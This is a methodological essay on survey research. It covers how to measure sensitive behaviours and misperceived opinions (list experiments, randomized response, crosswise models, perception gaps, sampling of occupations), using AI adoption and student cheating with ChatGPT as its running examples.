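Many surveys use a simpler version in which each respondent flips a coin. Those who get heads answer the sensitive question truthfully, and those who get tails say yes regardless. If 80 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them said it because they got tails. The other 30 or so yeses came from the roughly 50 people who answered the question, so an estimated 60% of people would truthfully answer yes.

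The coin version requires some people without the trait to say yes, and some of them refuse because it sounds like a confession. Suppose nobody in a sample has the trait and a tenth of those who get tails refuse to say yes. Then 45% of the sample says yes, and the calculation gives (0.45 − 0.50) / 0.50, or −10%. A negative share is obviously wrong, but if the true share were 30%, the same refusals would lower the estimate to 20%, which looks plausible.

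### List experiments

The list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in 1984, hides the sensitive answer in a count. A pollster randomly splits the sample in two. One half sees four harmless items, such as "I have taught a drawing class" and "I have illustrated a book". The other half sees the same four plus "I have used an image generator for paid work". Everyone reports how many items apply to them, but not which ones.

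Because chance decides who sees which list, the harmless items should apply equally often in both halves, apart from sampling error. Any difference between the averages should therefore come from the extra item:

share with the sensitive trait = average count on the long list − average count on the short list.

If the averages are 2.45 and 2.10, the estimate is 0.35, or 35%.

The harmless items add a lot of noise, and only half the sample sees the item that matters. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is

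1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124,

or about 12 points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of 3 points. In a typical list experiment, Blair and colleagues calculate, the variance is about 14 times that of a direct question. A pollster would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question to 2,000.

Comparing two sides of a dispute is even harder. If the 1,000 people are 500 illustrators and 500 office workers, the margin of error is about 18 points for each group and 25 for the difference between them. The list experiment might remove the bias in both groups and still fail to detect the true 20-point gap in the example above.

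The method also assumes that people count the sensitive item truthfully. Someone to whom all five items apply may not, because answering "five" would reveal that the sensitive one does. Answering "none" can be equally revealing if the embarrassing answer is that the item doesn't apply. Designers reduce this risk by including one harmless item that applies to nearly everyone and another that applies to hardly anyone. The other assumption is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people count the rest. An illustrator who has just read about image generators might become stricter about what counts as having "illustrated a book".

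Careless answers can also distort the estimate. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, so the method estimates that half of them have the sensitive trait. Like the bogus respondents in opt-in panels, they distort estimates of rare traits the most. If 10% of the sample answer at random and the true share is 2%, the expected estimate is 6.8%. Warner's spinner has the same weakness, because it also estimates that half of the people who say yes or no at random have the trait.

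Two methods can make list experiments more precise. In a double list experiment, each respondent sees two different lists, one of which, chosen at random, includes the sensitive item. This roughly halves the variance, so a 12-point margin of error falls to about 9. The other method adds a direct question and uses the list only for people who don't openly admit to the trait. It reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in its developers' applications, but it treats every open admission as true.

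In a polarized community, what people openly admit to may be false. Office workers under pressure to embrace AI, for example, have a reason to say they have used it when they haven't. In *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, Hatz and Randahl (2024) simulated surveys of 2,000 people in which two groups misreported in opposite directions. The combined method overestimated how common the trait was, while the simple difference between the two lists remained correct on average. A common check for faulty list experiments also wrongly flagged valid ones once the smaller group made up about a quarter of the sample.

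The simulations also show how a pollster could wrongly conclude that a topic isn't sensitive. Researchers often measure misreporting by subtracting the list estimate from the direct one. When the two groups' errors cancel, that difference shrinks towards zero even though both are misreporting. Hatz and Randahl advise researchers to decide in advance which groups might feel different pressures and analyse them separately. However, a standard list would need more than 1,500 illustrators just to bring their margin of error down to 10 points.

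### The crosswise model and endorsement experiments

The crosswise model does the work of Warner's spinner without a spinner. Respondents read a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born between January and March. They then report only whether their two answers are the same or different. If a quarter of mothers were born in those months,

share answering "same" = 0.25 × π + 0.75 × (1 − π).

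If 65% answer "same", π is 20%. Neither answer sounds like an admission, so people have no obviously safe one to choose. *Pouring water into wine* notes that the model seems easier to run and understand than methods that use a random device, though Bursztyn and colleagues consider its instructions slightly more complex. People who answer at random are again counted as if half of them had the trait.

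Endorsement experiments measure feelings about a person or organisation. A pollster could ask a sample of people to rate a plan for labelling AI-generated images, but first tell half of them that a particular AI company supports it. If support is lower in that half, people probably think badly of the company, although nobody has had to say so. Researchers have used such experiments to measure support for militant groups, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. The experiment measures a change in support for the plan, so it doesn't directly show what share of people dislike the company. Respondents may also treat the endorsement as information about the plan. Someone with no feelings about the company could reasonably suspect that a plan it supports is too weak.

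### Tests against known answers

The best evidence for indirect questioning comes from a 2011 Mississippi referendum on whether to declare that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before the vote, 44% of likely voters planned to oppose the measure, but 57.6% of voters rejected it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) later surveyed 2,655 people whom state records listed as having voted, and compared their answers with official results in 19 counties.

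The direct question underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points in most counties. All three indirect methods came much closer. Randomized response and the endorsement experiment had the least bias, sometimes only a tenth as much as the direct question, though the endorsement estimates were noisier. The list experiment was more biased than those two but still better than asking directly. More people declined to answer under randomized response than under the other indirect methods, but fewer than under the direct question.

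Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties with more "no" votes than their support for the Republican candidate for governor would predict, because they expected more concealment there. The study is therefore a good test of the methods, but it doesn't show how much people usually misreport. Only 5.3% of the people they tried to reach responded, so some of the direct question's error may be nonresponse bias. However, respondents were similar across question types, so nonresponse wouldn't easily explain why the indirect methods did better.

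County results show whether an estimate is right on average, but an average can be right because false denials and false admissions cancel out. Detecting these errors requires knowing the truth about each respondent, so Bursztyn and colleagues looked for studies that checked individual answers. In one study of Ugandan firms, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly. But the only two list experiments the reviewers found with individual checks were even less accurate than direct questions. In Uganda, the list had a false-positive rate of about 18%, compared with 5% for the direct question. In the other study, on voter turnout, people seemed to give a plausible number without working through the list.

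Randomized response also performed poorly in many of the reviewed studies, and its accuracy varied widely. The procedure may have confused people, or its elaborate privacy protections may have made them think the question was dangerous. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of respondents said they had completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. Rosenfeld and colleagues got better results, perhaps partly because they gave people a practice round, which they considered important.

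Many earlier evaluations could not have revealed these failures, because researchers assumed that the method with the higher estimate of an embarrassing behaviour was more accurate. Wolter and Diekmann (2021) point out in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that a technique can raise the estimate by counting people who don't have the trait. If nobody has a trait and 10% of respondents answer a crosswise question at random, the estimate will be 5%. A researcher who assumes that more is better will prefer this to a direct question that correctly finds zero.

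Höglinger, in *Evaluating Sensitive Question Techniques*, reports that with real respondents the crosswise model gave clearly wrong estimates for two traits that nobody in the sample had. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found that most earlier validation studies had not considered false positives. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, compared what participants reported about cheating in two online games with whether they had actually cheated. Direct questions could miss more than half of the cheating, but, as the title suggests, a higher estimate was not necessarily more accurate.

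The crosswise model still has defenders. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, write that studies have repeatedly found its estimates more valid than those from direct questions. But Höglinger warns that several earlier validations could not have detected the defect. *Pouring water into wine* tested the model differently, with a survey about giving blood. People tend to overstate good deeds, so more honest answers should lower the estimate, whereas random ticking should push it towards 50%. The study was critical of the model.

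### How large the bias usually is

Even when these techniques work, they are worth using only if direct answers are biased enough to justify the loss of precision. Blair and colleagues compared estimates from 264 list experiments on sensitive topics with answers to direct questions.

| Topic | Average difference in direct answers | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated by 14 points | 21 |
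| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated by 8 points | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated by 8 points | 19 |
| Voting | Overstated by 7 points, possibly by chance | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Overstated by 4 points, possibly by chance | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated by 1 point, possibly by chance | 12 |

The two methods' results differ most on topics where an honest answer could bring punishment. On prejudice, where the expected consequence is mostly disapproval, the researchers were surprised to find almost no bias. Any faults in the list experiments affect these differences. The averages also hide a lot of variation, and list experiments are too noisy to rule out biases of a few points.

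To decide between the methods, a pollster can compare their total errors. For each method, the typical total error is √(bias² + standard error²), where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. With 1,000 people, the standard error is about 5.8 points for a typical list experiment and 1.6 for a direct question. If the list is unbiased, the two methods are equally accurate when the direct question's bias is

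√(5.8² − 1.6²) = 5.6 points.

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives the same threshold, and one of 3.9 points for 2,000 people. By this standard, 98 of the 264 list experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

### A list experiment on cheating with ChatGPT

Students had strong reasons to give false answers when Nguyen and Goto (2024) surveyed them at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023 for *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*. Four of the university's schools sent the invitations through their own management systems, and these schools regularly warned students that academic misconduct, including cheating with AI, could lead to expulsion.

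The 1,386 respondents were each randomly given one of three lists of statements and counted how many applied to them. The control group of 457 saw four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark or planning to take a summer course. The second group's list added a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT, and the third group's list added one about intending to do so. Afterwards, the control group answered both sensitive questions directly. The margins in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

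| | Direct question | List experiment | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7%, give or take 13 points | 14 points, give or take 14 |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6%, give or take 14 points | −1 point, give or take 14 |

Nguyen and Goto conclude that students conceal cheating when asked directly. The data only just support this, since the difference before rounding is 14.0 points and its margin of error is 13.7. The true share of cheaters could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. The study describes the gap as "almost threefold", which makes it sound much better established than it is.

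Students were more than twice as likely to admit that they planned to cheat as to admit that they had cheated. Fear of punishment could explain this, because a school can punish a student for cheating but hardly for planning to. More students may also have intended to cheat than had yet done so, since ChatGPT had existed for only about six months.

Random answering could have produced some of the gap. About 35% of the sample would have had to pick numbers at random to raise the estimate from 9.6% to 23.7%. That much random answering would also have raised the estimate for intending to cheat from the 22.5% who admitted it openly to about 32%, but the list gave 21.6%. This is some evidence that random answering doesn't explain the whole gap, though the margins of error are too wide to settle it.

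The results for smaller groups are much weaker. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in later years of study had cheated, 43 points more than among newly enrolled women. This implies that about −10% of the newly enrolled women had cheated. Chance can easily produce such an impossible estimate when few people see each list. Nguyen and Goto nevertheless recommend managing male students and some older students more closely, but a university would need much better evidence before singling out any group.

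Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a modified list experiment in Britain and found that most of the students surveyed were using generative AI. This study and the Vietnamese one measured what students do, so neither can show whether people also hide their opinions of AI. People who conceal their use may be open about their views. An illustrator, for example, might hide her use of an image generator but sincerely tell everyone that she dislikes the technology.

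A pollster could adapt the method to opinions by adding an item such as "I think image generators are good for my profession". But this would be worthwhile only if the bias were large. Expressing an unpopular view of AI in a national survey carries little risk of punishment in a democracy, so questions about AI there are more like those about prejudice than those about authoritarian rulers. The bias could be much larger in a firm that judges its staff on their enthusiasm for AI.

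### When plain anonymity is the better choice

Indirect questioning makes most sense when people fear serious consequences and don't trust whoever holds the data. The survey should have several thousand respondents, clear instructions and a practice round. It should also ask about a trait that nobody has, so the pollster can see how many false positives the method produces. Even a noisy estimate may then be worthwhile, because hiding the answers protects respondents if the data leak.

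In most other cases, a direct question in an anonymous online survey is better. It removes the interviewer and anyone listening nearby, who may be the only audience that matters, and it loses no precision. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment in Norway in which researchers randomly assigned people to a phone or web survey and checked their answers against voting records. By phone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% online. For face-to-face surveys, Blair and colleagues suggest a secret ballot or questions played through headphones, which also conceal answers from people nearby without making the estimates less precise.

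Asking people directly in an online survey can still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues asked 180 chatbot users whether they had ever hidden their use, 112 said yes, though some of the others may have held back.

To keep answers anonymous, a survey of a small profession should collect only the personal details it needs. ZIP code, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify about 87% of Americans. An employer that wants honest answers about AI can have an outside organisation run the survey and report results only for large groups. The promise of anonymity should be short and plain, because dwelling on it may make people wonder what they have to fear.

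Without using lists or spinners, a pollster can test whether employees' answers depend on who might see them. She could randomly send half of a firm's employees an anonymous survey run by outsiders and the other half the same questions through the firm's own system. With 500 people in each half, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points. Comparing a list experiment with a direct question, using 1,000 people, would have the same chance only if the bias were about 16 points. If the two halves give the same answers, the employees may be honest in both surveys or may distrust both, so the pollster should also ask whether they believed that their employer couldn't see their answers.

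## Asking people what others do and think

A pollster can also avoid embarrassing people by asking them about someone else. An illustrator who hides her use of image generators can estimate how many other illustrators use them without revealing her own use, and her estimate may hint at what people conceal. Pollsters also ask such questions to learn how accurately groups see each other, by measuring the errors in their estimates. These two uses conflict, because the more people misjudge others, the less pollsters can learn about hidden behaviour from their estimates.

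### Students' own use of AI and their peers'

In *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), 338 University of Chicago undergraduates answered questions about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it, but students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025), Imas adds that the most common answer for students' own use was zero or one day a week, while the median answer for their peers' use was four to five days.

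Every respondent is also somebody's peer, so the questions about own use and peers' use should produce the same share of users if students report their own use truthfully and estimate their peers' use correctly on average. Ling and colleagues argue that the self-reports are too low because students are ashamed.

To test this, they showed both figures to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. The students mostly cited shame and a fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago. The Hechinger Report quotes some who said admitting to AI use would make a student look "lazy" or unable to do coursework independently. Another thought students feared expulsion.

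These explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because the 98 students were explaining other people's answers. A student who believes that nearly everyone uses AI will naturally conclude that many who deny it are lying. One respondent gave the opposite explanation, that a few students rely on AI for coursework and lead others to assume that most do.

Imas puts the true share at about 90%, though he acknowledges that nobody has measured it. He says he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks to the back of his class. Students may form their impressions the same way, and an open chatbot window is easier to notice than the lack of one.

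### Which figure is wrong

Some of the gap may come from the question's wording rather than from error. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student on campus uses AI. Suppose the question took that form, exactly 60% of students used AI, and everyone knew it. Every student could correctly answer that the average student uses AI, so the survey would report 60% for students themselves and 100% for their peers. The answers about days per week are better evidence of a real discrepancy, but a pollster who wants comparable figures should ask what percentage of students use AI.

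Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, asked students at Middlebury College in Vermont during the winter of 2024–25 to estimate what percentage of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average guess was 64.5%, and 62.0% of students reported using it at least a few times a month. The guess was nearly accurate if students took "regularly" to mean at least a few times a month. If they took it to mean every week, the guess was nearly 28 points too high, because only about 37% used AI that often.

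The gap also depends on the task. Contractor and Reyes cite Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey of Dartmouth College undergraduates, in which 66% said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts and the average guess for peers was 72%. For drafting essays, the figures were 17% and 63%. Shame could explain this pattern, since using AI to draft an essay is more likely to break the rules. Gossip could also explain it, since a story about a classmate who cheated is more interesting than one about someone who looked something up.

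Studies of student drinking found a similar gap. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises surveys that Prentice and Miller published in 1993, in which Princeton undergraduates rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed other students were. Prentice and Miller concluded that students misjudged one another, whereas Ling and colleagues attributed the gap in their own study to students misreporting themselves. The gap alone can't show which explanation is right, but other evidence could. The table uses the Chicago figures and treats the 90% as an estimated share.

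| Test | If students hide their own use | If students overestimate their peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage logs from a random sample of students | Near 90% | Near 60% |
| List experiment | Near 90% | Near 60% |
| Stronger promise of anonymity | More students admit to using AI | Little change |
| Same questions at a firm that encourages AI | Own reports exceed estimates for colleagues | Estimates for colleagues still exceed own reports |

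The last test comes from Imas's suggestion that workers may exaggerate their AI use where managers approve of it. Each test has drawbacks. With 338 students, a list experiment would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so it could barely distinguish 60% from 90%. Logs from accounts that a university provides would leave out personal accounts, and students who hide their use may refuse to hand over their own logs.

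Kapoor reports on a larger study, in which Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues used an indirect method to survey more than 95,000 students at 20 public universities in spring 2024. They estimated that at least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov calls this estimate conservative because it counts only students who recognised that their use was not allowed. Asking students in a similar survey how many of their classmates cheat would show how far their guesses are from the indirect estimate.

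Even when many people admit to a behavior, others may still be hiding it. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) found that about a third of students who had generated code with AI admitted to plagiarism, and concluded that students are not shy about this in anonymous surveys. But we can't tell from this result how many of the other two thirds had plagiarized without admitting it. Only one of the 15 students invited to an interview accepted.

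### Questions about friends and colleagues

A social-circle question asks about people the respondent knows, such as "Of the illustrators you talk to, how many use image generators for paid work?" Respondents can answer from what they have seen and heard, whereas guesses about strangers rely more on news stories and on social media feeds, where a few prolific users write most of the posts. Social circles also include people who never answer surveys. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported in 2018 that asking people how their contacts would vote predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than asking people how they would vote themselves.

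However, well-connected people belong to many circles, which can bias the result. Suppose a fifth of illustrators know 40 colleagues each and the rest know 10 each. If 60% of the well-connected group and 20% of the others use image generators, the true share is 28%. When a pollster adds up the contacts reported by a random sample, well-connected illustrators will make up half of those contacts, and the estimate will be 40%.

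Friends also hide things from each other, so social-circle questions are more useful for votes, which friends often discuss, than for secret AI use. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people guessed on average that 42.4% of Americans use chatbots to write or edit messages, which the paper describes as an underestimate. They thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were substantially less likely to do so than Americans in general. Their friends may have hidden it, or people may like to think their friends write their own messages. Either way, a social-circle question would have made the underestimate worse.

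The same result suggests that people don't always overestimate how much others use AI. But *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes another study of messages, in which people expected others to use AI tools for communication more often than they would themselves.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of people will give each answer. They then earn a score for their own answer:

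score = ln(share who gave the answer / share predicted to give it).

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted, and respondents earn a further bonus for predicting accurately.

People benefit from answering honestly because their own behaviour is evidence about everyone else's. Suppose illustrators know that either 60% or 20% of their profession uses image generators, and at first consider both equally likely. An illustrator is three times as likely to use one if the true figure is 60% than if it is 20%, so one who does should give the higher figure a probability of 75%. She then predicts that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, of the profession uses them. By the same reasoning, an illustrator who doesn't use one predicts 33%.

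If the true share is 60%, the average prediction will be about 43%, so "yes" will be more common than predicted. If the true share is 20%, the average prediction will be about 37%, and "yes" will be less common than predicted. The image-generator user thinks the first case is much more likely, so her expected score is about 0.11 if she admits her use and −0.19 if she denies it. For someone who doesn't use one, "no" has the higher expected score.

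This works only under demanding assumptions. The sample must be large, and respondents must start from the same background beliefs, treat their own answer as evidence of what others think, and care more about the payment than about keeping their views secret. They must also expect everyone else to answer honestly. If the Chicago students had received scores, "yes" would have earned ln(0.6 / 0.9), or −0.41, and "no" would have earned ln(0.4 / 0.1), or 1.39. If many of the students who said "no" had been lying, they would still have earned the higher score.

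Prelec, Seung and McCoy later used predictions to find the correct answer to a factual question. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people chose another. Suppose 100 illustrators say whether a website's contract lets it train AI on their uploads, and the correct answer is "yes". Sixty haven't read the contract, answer "no" and expect 80% to agree with them. Forty have read it, answer "yes" and expect 70% to answer "no", because they know few people read contracts. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%, or 24%. Since 40% answered "yes", the rule correctly picks "yes".

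The rule assumes that better-informed people know others are likely to be wrong. It can fail when a false belief is more common than expected. If 10% of people believed a false rumour and everyone predicted that only 3% would, the rule would pick the rumour. It also requires a question with a correct answer, so an official can't use it to decide which AI policy the public should have.

### Perception gaps, pluralistic ignorance and false consensus

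A perception gap is the difference between what a group thinks and what others believe it thinks. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. If Democrats guessed 30% on average, the perception gap would be 19 points.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group collectively misjudge their own group, often because many of them wrongly think their private view is unusual. False consensus is the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't hold it. Both can occur together. Suppose 70% of illustrators privately accept image generators, but those who accept them guess that 45% do, and those who don't guess 30%. Both groups underestimate acceptance, which is pluralistic ignorance, and those who accept image generators give the higher guess, which is false consensus. *Misperceptions of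 climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) defines false consensus more strictly, as overestimating how common one's own view is. The illustrators who accept image generators would not meet that definition because they underestimate how common their view is.

There is some evidence of pluralistic ignorance about AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which reduced their own intention to adopt it.

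Fear of disapproval can sustain mistaken beliefs about what others think. *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that people exaggerate how harshly political allies would judge them for changing their minds, and so hide their doubts. An illustrator who has come to accept image generators might stay quiet for the same reason, leaving her colleagues to believe that everyone still opposes the tools.

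A pollster shouldn't assume whether people will underestimate or overestimate how many others hold a view. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in seven of 11 countries underestimated the share of their compatriots who thought climate change was mainly caused by humans, with the largest gap in Brazil, at 12 percentage points. People in the other four overestimated it, by as much as 17 points in China.

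### What language-technology researchers believed about their field

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early survey of this kind within AI, conducted in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The respondents worked on natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling human language. They said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 researchers, about 5% of those who had published enough to qualify.

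| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Keeping authors anonymous during review justifies limits on sharing their papers | 63% | About 51% |
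| Most research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion at the time didn't reflect what researchers thought. They warn that such mistakes can lead people to avoid research they consider important, or to waste effort defending a view that most colleagues already share.

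The predictions in the table contain less information than they seem to. Agreement ranges from 17% to 67%, but the average prediction stays between 47% and 51%. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 0–20%, and people who picked a band at random would average 50%. Their predictions would look accurate for an evenly split question and badly wrong for a lopsided one. Some researchers surely overestimated support for scaling, but others may have had no idea. A perception gap study should therefore publish the full range of guesses and let people say they don't know.

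The survey respondents may also not have been representative of the field. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. If the sample was unrepresentative, a prediction that didn't match the survey results could still have been right about the field. Researchers who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident missed by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

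### What the parties, and AI workers, believe about others

No published survey seems to have asked Democrats and Republicans to estimate each other's views of AI. The closest question, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, was about political leaders. On regulating AI, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done about the same as Donald Trump, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. So some partisans see little difference between the leaders on AI, but they may see a larger or smaller difference between the parties' voters.

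On subjects other than AI, partisans make large mistakes about what the other side thinks. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 500 partisans about environmentally friendly shopping. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about 1.5 standard deviations, enough to think that the average Republican opposes green products rather than moderately supporting them. Republicans' error about Democrats was about a sixth as large. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), partisans overestimated the other side's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on every question. Mistakes about AI could be quite different, because the parties' positions on it are newer and have recently swapped.

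Evidence about AI workers is also thin. EMARKETER reports a Pew finding that 79% of AI experts thought consumers used AI several times a day, while 27% of consumers did. The 79% is a share of experts, not their estimate of how many consumers do this, so the 52-point difference doesn't measure the experts' error. Those experts were still probably wrong about the typical consumer, unless many people use AI without noticing it.

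The evidence on what AI workers think the public believes is mostly anecdotal. Eileen Yam of Pew told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that it "warms my heart" when people are surprised by how much experts and the public differ. A proper test would ask AI workers to estimate the percentages in Pew's public surveys before seeing them.

### Whether correcting these beliefs changes views

People can change their beliefs about the other side without changing their views on the issue. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in September 2025 in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each participant chose a political issue, most often the economy, and discussed it briefly with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and to agree or disagree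 with the participant. The experiment wasn't about opinions of AI.

Before the conversation, participants placed the two parties' positions about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. Among people whose chatbot agreed with them, those given a chatbot from the other party afterwards perceived a gap almost 10 points smaller than those given one from their own party. The difference in how warmly they felt towards the two parties was also about 5 points smaller. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them had weaker effects, partly because people felt colder towards that party. None of these conversations measurably changed people's own positions.

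When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. Only people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still showed an effect, seeing that party as further from their own views. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated conversations might last longer, but participants liked the surprising conversations less than talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them.

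The chatbots also didn't give participants accurate figures about either party, so a smaller perceived gap was not necessarily more accurate. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* did check accuracy, and found that talking to a chatbot that represented the other party improved people's estimates. This was especially true for Democrats, because the Republican chatbot described Republicans more accurately than Democrats' own beliefs did. A less accurate chatbot could make the estimates worse, and in other research simulated partisans have exaggerated the parties' hostility.

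Publishing real figures is simpler. The Hechinger Report describes how colleges once worried that warnings about binge drinking made it seem normal, and began to publicise that most students drink moderately. According to some public health officials, fewer students then reported drinking heavily. Some students may have changed their answers but not their drinking.

A university could try the same with AI. In a survey that Contractor and Reyes cite, about 40% of Dartmouth students felt they had to use AI on assignments because so many of their peers did. If only 60% of Chicago's students use AI, publishing that figure might relieve the pressure. But if 90% do, publishing the 60% figure would spread a falsehood, so the university should check the self-reports before using them to correct students' beliefs about their peers.

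## Surveys of affected occupations and AI researchers

A pollster can reach nearly every American household through a list of postal addresses, but no such list exists for illustrators or programmers. National samples include too few of them to estimate their views precisely. If 1% of adults belong to a group, a random survey of 1,000 adults will include about 10 of them, though by chance the number could be anywhere from 4 to 16. With 10 respondents, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points requires nearly 400 members of the group, which would take a national survey of almost 40,000 people.

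People also disagree about who counts as a member of an affected occupation. Official statistics usually classify workers by their main job, so an art teacher who sells illustrations at weekends counts as a teacher. Suppose 1,000 people illustrate full time and 3,000 part time, and 70% of the full-timers and 40% of the part-timers want limits on image generators. The share of "illustrators" who want limits is 70% if only full-timers count and 47.5% if both groups do. A trade association and an AI company could each accurately quote the figure it prefers. A survey of working illustrators also leaves out those who gave up when their clients switched to generators, so it can understate the damage.

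### The tech workers in AIPI's poll

Campaigners sometimes infer a stakeholder group's views from its members' answers in a national or state poll. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported in July 2024 that 64% of voters who worked in the tech industry supported the disputed bill and 17% opposed it. The poll's margin of error applied to the full sample of 1,000 respondents, and the announcement didn't give the number who worked in tech.

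The published percentages allow a rough estimate. On the question about a new state agency, 71% of tech workers, 51% of other voters and 53% of the whole sample were in favour. If tech workers made up a share w of the weighted sample, then

0.71 × w + 0.51 × (1 − w) = 0.53,

which gives a w of 10%. Because the percentages are rounded, this question alone would allow anything from 5% to 15%. The same calculation for the other questions narrows the range to between 8% and 14%, so the 64% probably rests on about 100 people. The poll as a whole was only as precise as a simple random sample about a third of its size, and if that also holds for the tech workers, their margin is about 16 points.

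Among tech workers, supporters of the bill led opponents by 47 percentage points, a gap too large to be due to chance. But the poll can't show that tech workers were more likely to support the bill than other voters, 58% of whom did.

A bigger problem is that AIPI didn't weight the sample of 100 by occupation, so engineers, salespeople and support staff may not have been represented in their true proportions. Few of the respondents can have worked on the very large models the bill covered. The poll is fair evidence against the claim that California's tech workers were mostly hostile to the bill, but we can learn almost nothing from it about employees of the companies the bill would have regulated.

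### Ways to build a sample

| Where the names come from | Who tends to be missing | Where it works best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership list of a union or association | People who never joined, often newcomers and part-timers | Professions that most people join |
| Authors of conference papers | People who build products but don't publish | Researchers |
| Large screening survey | The same people who are missing from any national survey | Groups that aren't extremely rare |
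| Referrals from one member to another | People with few contacts in the profession | Informal or hidden groups |
| Open invitation | Anyone who doesn't see it or doesn't care | Collecting a wide range of experiences |

A pollster who has a list of a group's members can draw names at random and calculate the response rate. In a screening survey, the pollster asks a large sample one short question about their work and then interviews those who qualify. This is affordable when a random-sample panel already has its members' occupations on file, but a panel of 10,000 would still contain only about 100 members of a group that makes up 1% of adults. Opt-in panels are larger, but they attract people who lie about their occupation to get paid for taking the survey.

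Referral chains suit groups that nobody has listed. The pollster pays a few members to take part and to invite, say, three colleagues each, who are then paid to do the same. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed the best-known version, respondent-driven sampling, in the 1990s. He and Joan Jeffri later used it to survey jazz musicians, many of whom didn't belong to the musicians' union.

Like social-circle questions, chains reach well-connected people too often. In the earlier example, where well-connected illustrators knew 40 colleagues each and the others knew 10, this raised the estimated share using image generators from 28% to 40%. The pollster can correct it by asking how many colleagues each person knows. She then divides each person's answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, by their number of contacts:

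estimate = sum of (answer / contacts) / sum of (1 / contacts).

Suppose a referral chain reaches 50 illustrators with 40 contacts each and 50 with 10 contacts each, and that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second use image generators. Weighting each illustrator by the inverse of their number of contacts gives an estimate of (30/40 + 10/10) / (50/40 + 50/10), or 28%, for the share who use generators.

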